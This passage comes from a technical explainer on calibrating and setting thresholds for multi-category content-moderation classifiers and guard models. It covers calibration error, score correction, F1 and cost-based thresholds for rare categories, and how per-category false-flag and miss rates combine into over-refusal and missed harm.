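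In rare categories, mislabelled examples can outnumber real ones even when the labelling error rate is low. If self-harm occurs in 0.04% of prompts, 100,000 prompts contain 40 real cases. Annotators who wrongly mark one prompt in a thousand as self-harm add about 100 false cases, so about 71% of the items labelled "self-harm" are mislabelled. Overall agreement between annotators would still look excellent. For this reason, auditors at OpenAI rechecked each category separately, using ten items that annotators had labelled as violating and ten that the model had scored above 50%.

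It makes sense for annotators to recheck violating items with low scores and benign items with high scores, since these affect the threshold most. They should also recheck a random sample of the other items. If they recheck only the cases where the label and the classifier disagree, they will correct the label errors that overstate the classifier's error rate but leave those that understate it. The random sample matters even more when a language model supplies the labels, since it may miss the same coded insult as the classifier, and that error won't be counted unless someone rechecks the item.

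Discarding disputed items makes the calibration set too easy. Live traffic will still contain hard cases, so its error rates will be higher than those measured on the calibration set.

### When scores work as probabilities

A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 in a category really belong to it. (This is a separate matter from the calibration set, despite the name.) The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N decisions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

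ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|.

For a yes/no decision, confidence is the probability the model gives to the answer it chose. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 decisions. For 900 of them, its average confidence is 98% and it gets 90% right. For the other 100, its confidence is 70% and it gets 65% right. Its ECE is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 5% = 7.7%.

Guard models have tended to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Several models, including WildGuard, gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence.

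Some newer models are better calibrated. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how likely a text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two. Its average ECE across seven datasets was 8.75%, the lowest of the thirteen models, against 13.84% for the largest Qwen3Guard. But ECE varied more across datasets than between those two models. Llama Guard 3's ranged from 2.5% on one set of responses to 26.6% on another, so an operator has to measure ECE on its own traffic rather than rely on a published average.

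Even then, a useless classifier can have a low ECE. If self-harm occurs in 0.04% of prompts, a classifier that gives every prompt a self-harm score of 0.001 has an ECE of only 0.06% and never finds a case. In Hu's test, the model with the lowest ECE among the five ranked models missed 54% of harmful items. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, because it flagged nearly everything with high confidence. For a rare category, it is more informative than ECE to count how many of the items scoring close to a possible threshold are violating.

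### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides the classifier's raw number z by a constant T before turning it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

The operator chooses the temperature T that makes the labels of a held-out set most probable. A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. For example, a raw number of 4 gives a probability of 98% without correction, 81% with T = 2.7 and 61% with T = 9. Hu fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9 for six general-purpose language models, which cut their expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

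A temperature fitted on one dataset may help much less on another. Liu and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to the others. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and MD-Judge's average ECE on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Platt scaling uses p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))), where the operator fits both a and b. The constant b can correct for a change in how common harm is, which temperature scaling cannot do. Hu's benchmark is about half harmful, and a score of 0.9 calibrated on such a set means the odds of harm are 9 to 1. In traffic with 1% violating items, the odds shrink by a factor of 99 and the same score means a probability of only 8.3%, assuming that the benign and violating items otherwise resemble those in the benchmark.

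Isotonic regression sorts items by score and finds the best-fitting probabilities that never fall as the score rises, without assuming a particular curve. If four equal groups, from lowest score to highest, have violation rates of 2%, 10%, 6% and 40%, it gives the middle two the same probability, 8%. With only a few dozen violating items, it is likely to fit chance variations, so temperature or Platt scaling is usually safer for rare categories.

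None of these corrections improves the error trade-offs available for a single category. A strictly increasing correction g keeps items in the same order, so flagging scores at or above t is the same as flagging corrected scores at or above g(t). Isotonic regression can remove some of these trade-offs by giving the same probability to items that had different scores.

Correcting scores matters when several categories share one cutoff. Suppose a raw score of 0.6 means a 30% chance of hate but an 80% chance of a threat. A shared cutoff of 0.6 then flags hate at a much lower probability than threats. Correcting both scores puts them on the same scale, though setting a separate threshold for each category would also fix the mismatch. An operator also needs calibrated scores to derive a threshold from the relative harm of false positives and false negatives.

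Calibrating each category separately doesn't give the probability that an item violates at least one of them. If an item has a 30% chance of being hateful and a 30% chance of being violent, the chance that it is at least one of these ranges from 30%, if the two always occur together, to 60%, if they never do. Estimating this combined probability requires items that annotators have checked for both.

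### Scores stuck at zero or one

Some classifiers give nearly every item a score close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold. If 3% of benign items score exactly 1, the operator must either block all of them or block nothing, because no correction to the scores can separate tied items. The problem gets worse with more categories. If ten categories split a 1% over-refusal limit equally, each may wrongly flag only 0.1% of benign items. A category that blocks anything will then exceed its share if 0.2% of benign items tie at the top score.

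Guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict seem especially prone to this. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to classify safety and ran it with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe items at the default threshold of 0.5, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold to flag at most 1% of safe items, the model caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones, compared with 40.0% without reasoning at the same 1% limit.

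The team traced the problem by stopping the reasoning after each token and measuring the probability of "unsafe". In one example with an untuned model, the probability for a safe prompt rose from 9% to 99% by the end of the reasoning. The probability also rose steadily, on average, for safe items that the models wrongly flagged, so these errors scored as high as real violations.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an even more extreme case in a guard model for text and images. The model gave 99.8% of items a score of zero or one, and with a 1% limit on false positives it kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful items it catches). Na tested only one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, but the result fits the pattern that Chegini and colleagues found across several models.

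Na's model, ResponseGuard, produces a probability in a single pass without writing any reasoning. It had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. It was slightly better than the reasoning guard at detecting harmful responses and about 150 times faster. Good calibration didn't prevent over-refusal, though. When ResponseGuard checked responses sentence by sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of benign ones, probably in part because each new sentence was another chance for a false flag.

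A model's token probabilities are a better basis for thresholds than a confidence number it is asked to state. Chegini and colleagues compared the two using QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with its reasoning switched off. At a false-positive rate of 1%, stated confidence caught 10.0% of unsafe items on average, while token probabilities caught 30.6%. The model probably used too few distinct numbers to allow a precise threshold.

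Averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning may recover some of the loss. On one dataset of answers to questions about Covid, averaging caught 79.2% of unsupported answers at the 1% limit, compared with 70.6% with reasoning alone and 26.6% without reasoning. However, Chegini and colleagues tested it only on such factual errors, and it requires two runs per item.

Before setting any thresholds, an operator can check for saturation by sorting each category's benign calibration items by score. The operator should use unrounded scores where possible, since 0.9991 and 0.9999 both round to 1.00. If more benign items are still tied at the top score than the category's budget allows, the category needs a different score.

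## Setting each category's threshold separately

The simplest way to set ten thresholds is to treat the categories as ten unrelated yes/no problems. For each category, the operator uses a rule to compute a threshold from the calibration items' scores and labels in that category alone. Several such rules are in common use, and they can give very different thresholds on the same data.

### A threshold of 0.5 for every category

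Many systems flag every category at a threshold of 0.5. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) explains that standard learning methods implicitly use this threshold because they aim for the most accurate classifier. If the scores are calibrated, it gives the fewest total errors, counting a false flag and a miss as equally bad.

Even with perfectly calibrated scores, a shared threshold can work well in one category and fail completely in another. Here is an invented classifier that gives every item not shown a score close to zero:

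| Category | Items with a high score | Their score | Correct among them | Real cases elsewhere | Missed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110 | 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Threats | 250 | 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The scores for threats are accurate, since 40% of the items that score 0.4 are threats. But the classifier never gives a threat a score of 0.5 or higher.

Real categories also differ in how well a classifier can separate them, as the full list of precision-recall areas for OpenAI's moderation model shows:

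| Broad category | Area | Narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | involving minors 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | graphic 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | intent 0.826, instructions 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | threatening 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | threatening 0.711 |
| Illicit activity | 0.747 | violent 0.725 |

The area is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all levels of recall. OpenAI published the figures in June 2026, but they come from tests on public text data in September 2024, so they are weak evidence about newer classifiers. They also don't show the best threshold for any category.

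### Thresholds from the cost of each error

Elkan's alternative is to work out the threshold from the harm that each error does, which is the basis of the 1/(1 + L) rule for a miss L times as bad as a wrong block. Let c_FP be the cost of a false flag, c_FN the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the item belongs to the category. Flagging the item costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and leaving it costs p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

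p ≥ t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as an over-refusal, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. An item with a 10% chance of being a threat is then worth flagging. If an over-refusal counts as 1 unit of harm, flagging the item does 0.9 units of harm on average, and not flagging it does 2. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so an operator doesn't need to express either in money.

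The formula assumes that correct decisions have no cost. If a human reviewer checks every flag, and each check adds a cost equal to that of a false flag, the threshold doubles from 1/21 to 2/21, or 9.5%. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. An operator who assigns a cost of 20 to each missed threat and a benefit of 20 to each correct flag counts the same harm twice, which lowers the threshold from 1/21 to 1/41.

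The 4.8% is the probability of harm in live traffic, and the matching score can be far higher. If the scores are calibrated on data in which half the items are threats, but only 1% of live items are, the live odds of a threat at any given score are 99 times lower than the score implies. A live probability of 4.8% then corresponds to a score of 0.83. For a category that makes up 0.1% of traffic, the score would be 0.98. So an operator who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false flag may still need a threshold well above 0.5.

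This conversion requires calibrated scores and a known rate of harm. For classifiers that rank items well but give distorted probabilities, Elkan suggests finding the threshold empirically. Here, the operator would look for the score around which about one item in 21 belongs to the category.

### Thresholds for a fixed miss rate or false-positive rate

An operator who has already set error budgets can read the threshold off the sorted calibration scores without weighing how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the calibration set has 200 threats and the system may miss 5% of them. Ten threats may then score below the threshold, so the threshold is the 11th-lowest threat score. For a false-positive budget, the operator counts down from the highest benign score. If the threats category may flag 0.1% of 10,000 benign items, ten may score at or above the threshold, so the threshold must be just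 above the 11th-highest benign score.

These rules don't need calibrated probabilities, and the threshold doesn't move just because the harm becomes more or less common. But the two budgets can conflict. If the 11th-lowest threat scores 0.22 and the 11th-highest benign item scores 0.61, the threshold must be at most 0.22 to meet the miss budget and above 0.61 to meet the false-positive budget. No threshold meets both, so the operator has to relax a budget or find a better classifier.

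A threshold that produces exactly the maximum allowed number of misses on the calibration set will also tend to exceed the allowed miss rate on new items. With 200 threats and ten allowed misses, the true miss rate is above 5% about 58% of the time. Allowing fewer misses during calibration gives some margin.

### Thresholds that maximise F1

Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score on a labelled set. For one category,

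F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all items in the category).

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that with calibrated scores, the best threshold is half of the best achievable F1. Flagging one more item that has probability p of belonging to the category adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1, or equivalently if p is above F1/2. Since F1 is at most 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5.

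For the invented classifier, the best F1 is 0.94 for sexual content and 0.57 for threats. Each threshold is half the best F1, which gives 0.47 for sexual content and 0.29 for threats. The system now catches all 100 threats but also wrongly flags 150 items as threats.

By tuning for F1, the operator has made a judgement about harm without noticing it. Under the cost formula, a threshold of 0.47 treats a miss as 1.1 times as bad as a false flag, and a threshold of 0.29 treats it as 2.5 times as bad. Threats get the higher ratio only because the classifier is worse at recognising them. If a new version of the classifier got better at threats, tuning for F1 would raise the threshold and so treat each missed threat as less serious. As Lipton and colleagues point out, a threshold derived from costs depends only on the costs, while the F1 threshold depends on the classifier's performance on the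 whole batch of items.

The right decision on one item therefore depends on the others. In an example from the paper, an item has a 10% chance of belonging to a category. If no other item in the batch has a higher probability, flagging it maximises F1. If all the others are at 50%, the threshold is about one third, so the item is not flagged. So a threshold that maximises F1 on a benchmark where half the items are harmful will usually be wrong for live traffic.

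The rule works worst for a rare category that the classifier can't recognise at all. Lipton and colleagues proved that the best F1 then comes from flagging everything. They saw this happen when assigning 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles. Simplifying the input text had probably removed the rare words that identified some terms. When the team chose thresholds to maximise macro F1, the average over terms, the system assigned several very rare terms to more than a third of the test articles. One was "Platypus", which had a threshold of 0.0002. Maximising micro F1, which pools all the decisions, instead means never flagging such a category. In a moderation system, the macro version could block a large part of all traffic because of one category the classifier can't recognise, and the micro version would leave that category's harm unfiltered.

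### Why tuning on few examples overfits

Even a decent classifier can get an absurd threshold if the calibration set contains few real cases. Suppose an operator has 1,000 items, two of which are about self-harm, and tries every threshold. The result depends on where those two items happen to rank by score:

| Ranks of the two self-harm items | Best F1 | Items flagged at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
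| 400th and 990th | 0.005 | 400 |
| 1st and 400th | 0.667 | 1 |

One lucky or unlucky item moves the threshold from flagging 40% of traffic to flagging 0.1% of it.

The low threshold has the best F1 in the top row because F1 is zero for any threshold that catches no real cases, however few false flags it raises. Any threshold that catches at least one real case therefore scores higher, as Lin and Lin (2023) show in *On the Thresholding Strategy for Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification*. In one of their data sets, the threshold with the best F1 produced one correct flag and 1,419 false ones, for an F1 of 0.0014.

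Fan and Lin found in *A Study on Threshold Selection for Multi-label Classification* that the effect carried over to new data. One medical subject label had 28 examples among 5,000 training documents. The tuned threshold flagged 3,117 of 5,000 test documents, only 20 of them correctly. Tuning can also set thresholds too high. Lipton and colleagues simulated an uninformative classifier with a million items per run. When the category was rare enough, tuning mostly chose thresholds that flagged almost nothing, although flagging everything would have given the best expected F1.

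None of this means that the classifier's default threshold, such as 0.5, is safer. Fan and Lin compared default and tuned thresholds on ten data sets, and tuning raised the macro F1 on all of them. On the medical documents, the score nearly doubled, from 0.117 to 0.227.

### Older remedies from text categorisation

Researchers who sorted news and medical articles into topics faced this problem long before guard models existed. In 2001, Yang proposed setting a minimum F1, such as 0.1, and discarding the tuned threshold for any category where no threshold reaches that minimum. One version then sets the threshold to infinity, so the system never flags the category. A milder version uses the category's highest score in the validation data (labelled items held back for tuning).

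Fan and Lin tested the milder version. For the label with 3,117 flags, it raised the threshold so far that the system flagged no documents and missed all 27 real cases. For extremely rare labels, it lowered the threshold, which Yang probably hadn't intended. Fan and Lin tuned on five separate portions of the data and averaged the thresholds. Some portions contained no real cases, and their highest score was often below the default threshold, which brought the average down. For a label with two training examples, the system went from catching neither of two test documents to catching one, but it also made two false flags. Across the medical data, the milder version raised the macro F1 from 0.227 to 0.247.

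A moderation team should be wary of any method that can switch off a category automatically. A topic label that never appears is a small loss, but a self-harm filter that never flags anything is a serious failure that overall averages would barely show. The tuning process should alert the operator if it disables a category.

Lin and Lin found that Yang's remedy can also miss easy cases. If three real cases score above every other item, a threshold at the highest score overall misses nearly all of them. Lin and Lin instead set the threshold at the highest score among items outside the category, which amounts to a false-positive budget of zero on the validation data. Because benign items are plentiful, an operator with few real cases could use a similar method with a small non-zero budget, but would still have too few real cases to estimate how much harm the threshold misses.

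Their other proposal is to smooth F1 by adding constants:

smoothed F1 = (a + 2 × correct flags) / (b + all flags + all items in the category).

In the top row of the self-harm example, with a = b = 1, flagging 400 items scores 3/403, or 0.007, while flagging none scores 1/3, so the low threshold is no longer chosen. With two real cases and these constants, the chosen threshold can never produce more than five false flags per correct one on the tuning data.

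The constants also need tuning, and when Lin and Lin chose them separately for each label, the method overfitted again on the two data sets with the most rare labels. One shared pair of constants worked better, matching or beating both ordinary tuning and Yang's remedy on macro F1 in all six data sets. Most of those data sets had far more labels than a moderation classifier, up to 30,938. With only ten categories, paying for more labelled examples is usually more sensible than relying on smoothing.

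### Evidence from guard models

Guard models don't necessarily do best at a threshold of 0.5 either. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, many of them about local customs and taboos. For two models trained specifically for moderation, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose.

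The two models' scores must have been far lower than the actual probability of harm. If the scores had been calibrated, an F1 peak at a threshold of 0.1 would mean a best F1 of only 0.2. But in two of the benchmark's three parts, about half the items are harmful, so flagging everything already gives an F1 of 0.67. The 0.1 threshold therefore corrects for these models' scores on this benchmark, and other models or traffic may need a quite different threshold.

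Moving the threshold hardly changed the results for a third model, the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B, which tended to flag too much at every threshold. Tasawong and colleagues also looked at "sensitive" items, which were neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. All three models often scored these close to 0 or 1, so a slightly stricter threshold wouldn't reliably catch them.

FlexBench, the severity benchmark that Ding and colleagues built, is a more direct test of re-tuning. Its 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompts with responses cover seven kinds of risk. The strict policy allows only benign items, the moderate one also allows low-severity items, and the loose one allows medium severity as well. For their own model, FlexGuard, they compared two ways of choosing a threshold. One uses the preset scores of 20, 40 and 60 from the scoring guide. The other tries all thresholds from 0 to 100 and keeps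 the one with the best F1 on a small validation set. Here are the F1 scores on prompts for FlexGuard and the re-tuned existing guards, with a row added for a rule that flags every item:

| System | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every item | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, tuned | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| WildGuard 7B, tuned | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, tuned | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
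| FlexGuard, preset thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, tuned | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

The top row falls only because the share of violating items falls. FlexGuard dropped much less than the other guards under the same change. Its smaller drop is better evidence for scoring severity than the other models' drops are, although FlexGuard had an advantage because it was trained using the same kind of severity guide that the annotators used.

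Tuning did surprisingly little for some guards. Under the loose policy, Qwen3Guard scored 67.06 with a tuned threshold and 66.74 with its built-in loose mode. Tuning raised Llama Guard 3's strict score from 48.3 to 66.7, but lowered WildGuard's score on responses under the moderate policy from 77.5 with its default decision to 54.55. Both tuned scores are exactly what flagging everything would give. The search probably chose a threshold that flagged every item, as expected in theory when scores are uninformative. Comparing each tuned threshold with the default and with flagging everything would catch this failure before deployment.

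Both studies tuned a single threshold for the whole item, so they are only indirect evidence about separate thresholds for each category. FlexBench has too few examples in some categories to tune separate thresholds. Its 2,000 responses include 38 with sexual content and five jailbreaks. A validation set of 400 items with the same mix would have about eight sexual items and one jailbreak, few enough to risk the overfitting that Lin and Lin describe.

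### What separate thresholds guarantee

If the calibration set resembles live traffic and is large enough, each threshold supports a claim about its own category. An operator might be able to say that the system flags at least 95% of threats as threats, or that the hate category flags at most 0.1% of benign items. Neither claim applies to the combined decision across all categories. Ten categories that each flag 0.1% of benign items can together block as many as 1% of them.

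The miss rates for individual categories don't determine the system's overall miss rate either. Suppose 50 items are only hateful, 50 are only violent and 50 are both. Each category then has 100 items, and each threshold misses five of them, or 5%. If the ten misses are items that each belong to only one category, and no other flag catches them, the system misses 10 of 150 items, or 6.7%. If they are ten different items that belong to both categories, the other category's flag blocks every one and the system misses none.

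The cost rule has the same gap. If an item has a 4% probability of violating each of ten categories, and a miss is 20 times as bad as an over-refusal, the system allows the item because no category reaches the 4.8% threshold. But the probability that it violates at least one category is between 4% and 40%, depending on how the categories overlap, and over most of that range blocking it would be the better decision.

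## How separate thresholds combine when any category can block

An operator who sets ten thresholds separately controls ten false-flag rates, but under the any-flag rule users notice only the combined one. Let a_k be the share of benign items that category k wrongly flags. The over-refusal rate R can't be lower than the highest of these rates or higher than their sum:

max a_k ≤ R ≤ a_1 + a_2 + … + a_K.

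With ten categories at 1% each, R is somewhere between 1% and 10%. If the flags are independent, a benign item avoids all ten with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so

R = 1 − (1 − a)^K = 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.56%.

For the invented service with 990,000 benign messages a day, that means about 94,700 wrong blocks a day. The number would be 99,000 if no two false flags ever fell on the same message, and 9,900 if all ten categories always wrongly flagged the same messages.

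Independence is therefore close to the worst case when error rates are low, because two independent 1% events rarely coincide. But Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*, warn that the joint error of several dependent estimates can exceed the independence formula. With ten categories at 1% each, the excess is at most 0.44 percentage points. At 10% each, the formula gives 65%, but the combined rate could reach 100%, the sum of the individual rates.

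Overlap doesn't change the total number of false flags, only how many items they fall on. Ten categories at 1% produce 0.1 false flags per benign item on average, so

R = (a_1 + … + a_K) / m,

where m is the average number of flags on a wrongly blocked item. It is 1.05 if the flags are independent and 10 if they always coincide.

It is hard to infer the false-flag rates of individual categories from the combined rate alone. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for reviewing logged conversations that flags an item when any of 14 category scores reaches 0.5. In the paper's tests, it wrongly flagged 11.6% of safe requests and 5.8% of safe responses. The safe requests included deliberately borderline ones, so the rate in ordinary traffic is probably lower. The average false-flag rate per category on requests could be anything from 0.8%, if the flags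 never overlap, to 11.6%, if all 14 categories always flag the same requests.

Some policies also combine flags with "and". *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a children's platform that removes an image if it shows children and either a weapon or physical violence. The paper writes "A or B" as 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B), where each flag is 1 or 0. This formula is exact for a single item, but using average rates for A and B assumes the flags are independent. Overlap between flags raises the combined rate under an "and" rule, whereas it lowers the rate under an "or" rule. If two flags each fire on 1% of benign items, both fire on 0.01% of benign items when they are independent, and on 1% when they always occur together.

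### A model with one common trigger

False flags in real systems probably overlap in part. Suppose that a share r of each category's false flags comes from one common trigger, such as profanity, that sets off all the categories, and that the rest are independent. The trigger then appears in a share ar of benign items. To keep its total rate at a, each category must wrongly flag a share b of the other benign items, where

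b = a(1 − r) / (1 − ar).

The system allows a benign item only if it contains no trigger and gets no other false flag, so

R = 1 − (1 − ar)(1 − b)^K.

With a = 1%, K = 10 and r = 0.5, the trigger appears in 0.5% of benign items, b is about 0.503%, and R is 5.4%. Here are the results for other values of r:

| Share of false flags from the trigger (r) | Over-refusal rate | Wrong blocks a day | Flags per wrongly blocked item |
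|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 94,700 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 7.9% | 78,400 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 53,300 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.8% | 27,500 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 9,900 | 10 |

The share r is almost the same as the correlation between any two categories' flags. For two flags that each have rate a, the correlation is

φ = (P(both) − a²) / (a(1 − a)),

which is 0 for independent flags and 1 for flags that always coincide. In this model, P(both) = ar + (1 − ar)b², and the correlation simplifies to r(1 − a)/(1 − ar). At a = 1%, it differs from r by less than 0.003.

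The common-trigger model is less reliable if the categories form clusters. Suppose five categories always flag the same benign items, the other five always flag another set, and the two sets are independent. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.44, and from that the model predicts an over-refusal rate of 5.9%. The true rate is 1 − 0.99², or 2.0%. An operator with labelled benign items should therefore apply all the thresholds together and count the blocked items, using the correlations to help explain that count rather than to replace it.

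### Why the same overlap increases misses

Take a message that is both hateful and violent, and suppose that each of the two categories catches 80% of such messages. If no other category flags the message, the system misses it only when both fail. With a miss rate m in each category and a correlation ρ between their misses,

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each of the two categories misses m = 20% of these messages, the system misses 4% when the misses are independent and 12% when their correlation ρ is 0.5. It misses 20% when both categories always miss the same messages, because the second then catches nothing that the first missed.

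At fixed thresholds, positive correlation lowers over-refusal and raises misses. The two effects can differ greatly in size, because any of the ten categories can wrongly block a benign message but usually only the true categories catch a violating one. Suppose 3,500 of the service's 10,000 violating messages belong to two categories and the rest to one, close to the 35% overlap that Mo and colleagues found in their benchmark. If each category catches 80%, the system misses 1,440 messages a day when the categories fail independently and 2,000 when they fail together. Wrong blocks fall from 94,700 to 9,900 over the same range of correlation. Corrections that account for the correlation can allow lower thresholds, which catch more harm but give up some of the reduction in wrong blocks.

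A category that doesn't match an item's label sometimes catches it anyway. Ovalle and colleagues measured this at a cutoff that flagged at most 5% of safe requests. The category on the item's label caught 75.3% of harmful requests, and all 14 categories together caught 78.6%. The help was very uneven:

| Labelled category of the request | Missed by that category | Caught by another category |
|---|---|---|
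| Sexual content | 25 | 12 |
| Illegal activities | 37 | 11 |
| Biological weapons | 24 | 0 |
| All 14 categories | 365 | 48 |

Sexual content overlaps with sex crimes, and illegal activities with fraud, which probably explains why other categories caught more of those requests. However, each test item has only one category label, so some of the 48 may also belong to a second category, and others may have been caught only because another category flagged them by mistake. The other 13 categories caught no additional biological weapons requests.

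Separate classifiers can come closer to independence. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that 163 of 344 test requests got past both monitors in one pair, compared with 149 expected if their misses were independent. For another pair, the figures were 190 and 192.

### Where the correlation comes from

Some categories overlap by definition, such as violence and graphic violence in OpenAI's moderation model. If a narrower category wrongly flags only items that its broad category also flags, it adds nothing to the over-refusal rate. If each of the model's thirteen categories wrongly flagged 1% of benign items, together they would block 12.2% of benign items if all thirteen were independent, but 5.9% if the seven narrower ones were nested inside six independent broad ones.

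A classifier's flags don't always follow the category definitions, though. In OpenAI's output for the war-film frame, threatening harassment scores 0.0022 and harassment in general only 0.0012. These scores are based only on text, not the image, but they show that the service doesn't force a narrower category to score lower than the broad one. Thresholds can also cause a mismatch. A severe narrower category often needs a low threshold to keep misses within a strict limit, so it may flag items that the broad category doesn't.

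Another cause is that the scores usually come from one shared network. OpenAI's earlier moderation model, which Markov and colleagues describe, had eight small output networks on top of a single language model. Ovalle and colleagues' classifier computes all 14 scores from the same internal summary of the message. If the shared part misreads a coded insult, several scores can be too low at once.

The shared part can also raise several scores at once. When Markov and colleagues probed their model for weaknesses, they found high hate and violence scores on texts with possible racial terms such as "black". They wanted the model to flag hatred of black people but not the sentence "I hate black cats!", so they added synthetic training examples and adjusted the mix of data. Before such a correction, a word like this raises the scores for at least two categories.

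Training labels can create a negative correlation between categories that often occur together. If a scam message is labelled only "fraud" and training treats every other category as absent, the model learns to give fraudulent messages a lower score for illegal activities. Ovalle and colleagues avoided this by leaving unlabelled categories on harmful items out of the training loss, except for at most one clearly unrelated category per item.

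Unclear lines between categories can lead to duplicate flags or missed violations. Under OpenAI's definitions, hate is aimed at groups defined by traits such as race or religion, and hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, is harassment. If it's unclear whether a group is protected, the classifier may flag an insult in both categories or score it 0.5 in each. In the second case, a system with both thresholds at 0.6 allows the message even though it breaks one of the two rules.

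Classifiers that make a single choice among categories produce negatively correlated flags. Their probabilities sum to 1, so if every threshold is above 0.5, at most one category can flag an item. False flags then never overlap, and ten categories that each falsely flag 1% of benign items together block exactly 10% of them. If each category has a false-flag rate of a, the correlation between two such flags is −a/(1 − a), or about −0.01 at a rate of 1%. Although small, this is the lowest correlation possible between two flags at that rate.

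Flags that never overlap would catch more violating items if each category's detection rate stayed the same. Two categories that each catch 45% of the violating items that fit both would together catch 90%, compared with 70% if their flags were independent. In practice the rates fall, because the two categories split the probability. An operator who only needs to decide whether to block can avoid this by summing the probabilities of all the harm categories and setting one threshold on the total.

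### How often harms occur together in public datasets

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) labelled about 334,000 question-and-answer pairs for 14 kinds of harm. The labels for discrimination and hate speech had a correlation of 0.408. If each label applied to 10% of the items, that correlation would mean that 47% of the items with one label also had the other. Violence also had a notable correlation with "non-violent unethical behavior". These categories can overlap because the violence category includes incitement and detailed instructions for crimes, which don't always require physical force. Animal abuse and misinformation had no correlation, possibly because both are uncommon in the dataset.

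These figures come from questions that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, and 55% of the pairs are unsafe. Markov and colleagues give label counts for a sample of OpenAI's production prompts, selected partly by score. About 40% of those prompts were violating, and the shares for the eight categories add up to 54%, or about 1.3 labels per violating prompt. Three of the eight categories are severe subcategories of others. If every prompt in a subcategory also had the broader label, this overlap would account for just over half of the labels beyond the first on each prompt.

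The measured overlap also depends on how the data is labelled. For NVIDIA's dataset, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, told human annotators to choose the smallest set of categories that fit and to avoid overlap where possible, which reduces the measured overlap. When three language models labelled the responses, the team kept every category that any of the three had named, which increases it. For their Singaporean benchmark, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, used a method better suited to measuring overlap. Three language models answered a separate yes-or-no question about each category for every text, and the majority answer became the label.

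Label counts can suggest how many violating items have a second category that might catch them, but not whether a classifier's false flags coincide on benign items, since those have no harm labels. Profanity might cause such overlapping false flags. Ghosh and colleagues accepted it as a match for sexual content, hate, harassment and graphic violence when they compared their categories with OpenAI's. A classifier that treats swearing as evidence of all four would probably flag some harmless jokes under several categories.

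### Measuring the correlation on benign and violating items

A single correlation computed over all traffic mixes benign and violating items. Suppose, for simplicity, that every violating item belongs to both of two categories. Each category flags 1% of benign items and 80% of violating items, and their flags are independent within each group.

| Items measured | Correlation between the two flags |
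|---|---|
| Benign items only | 0 |
| Violating items only | 0 |
| Test set with half of each | 0.65 |
| Traffic with 1% violating items | 0.35 |

The flags in the last two rows are correlated only because both are common on violating items and rare on benign ones. An operator who used 0.65 for all ten categories in the common-trigger model would predict an over-refusal rate of 4.1%, but the true rate with independent flags is 9.6%. Using 0.65 in the formula for misses would give 14.4% instead of the correct 4%.

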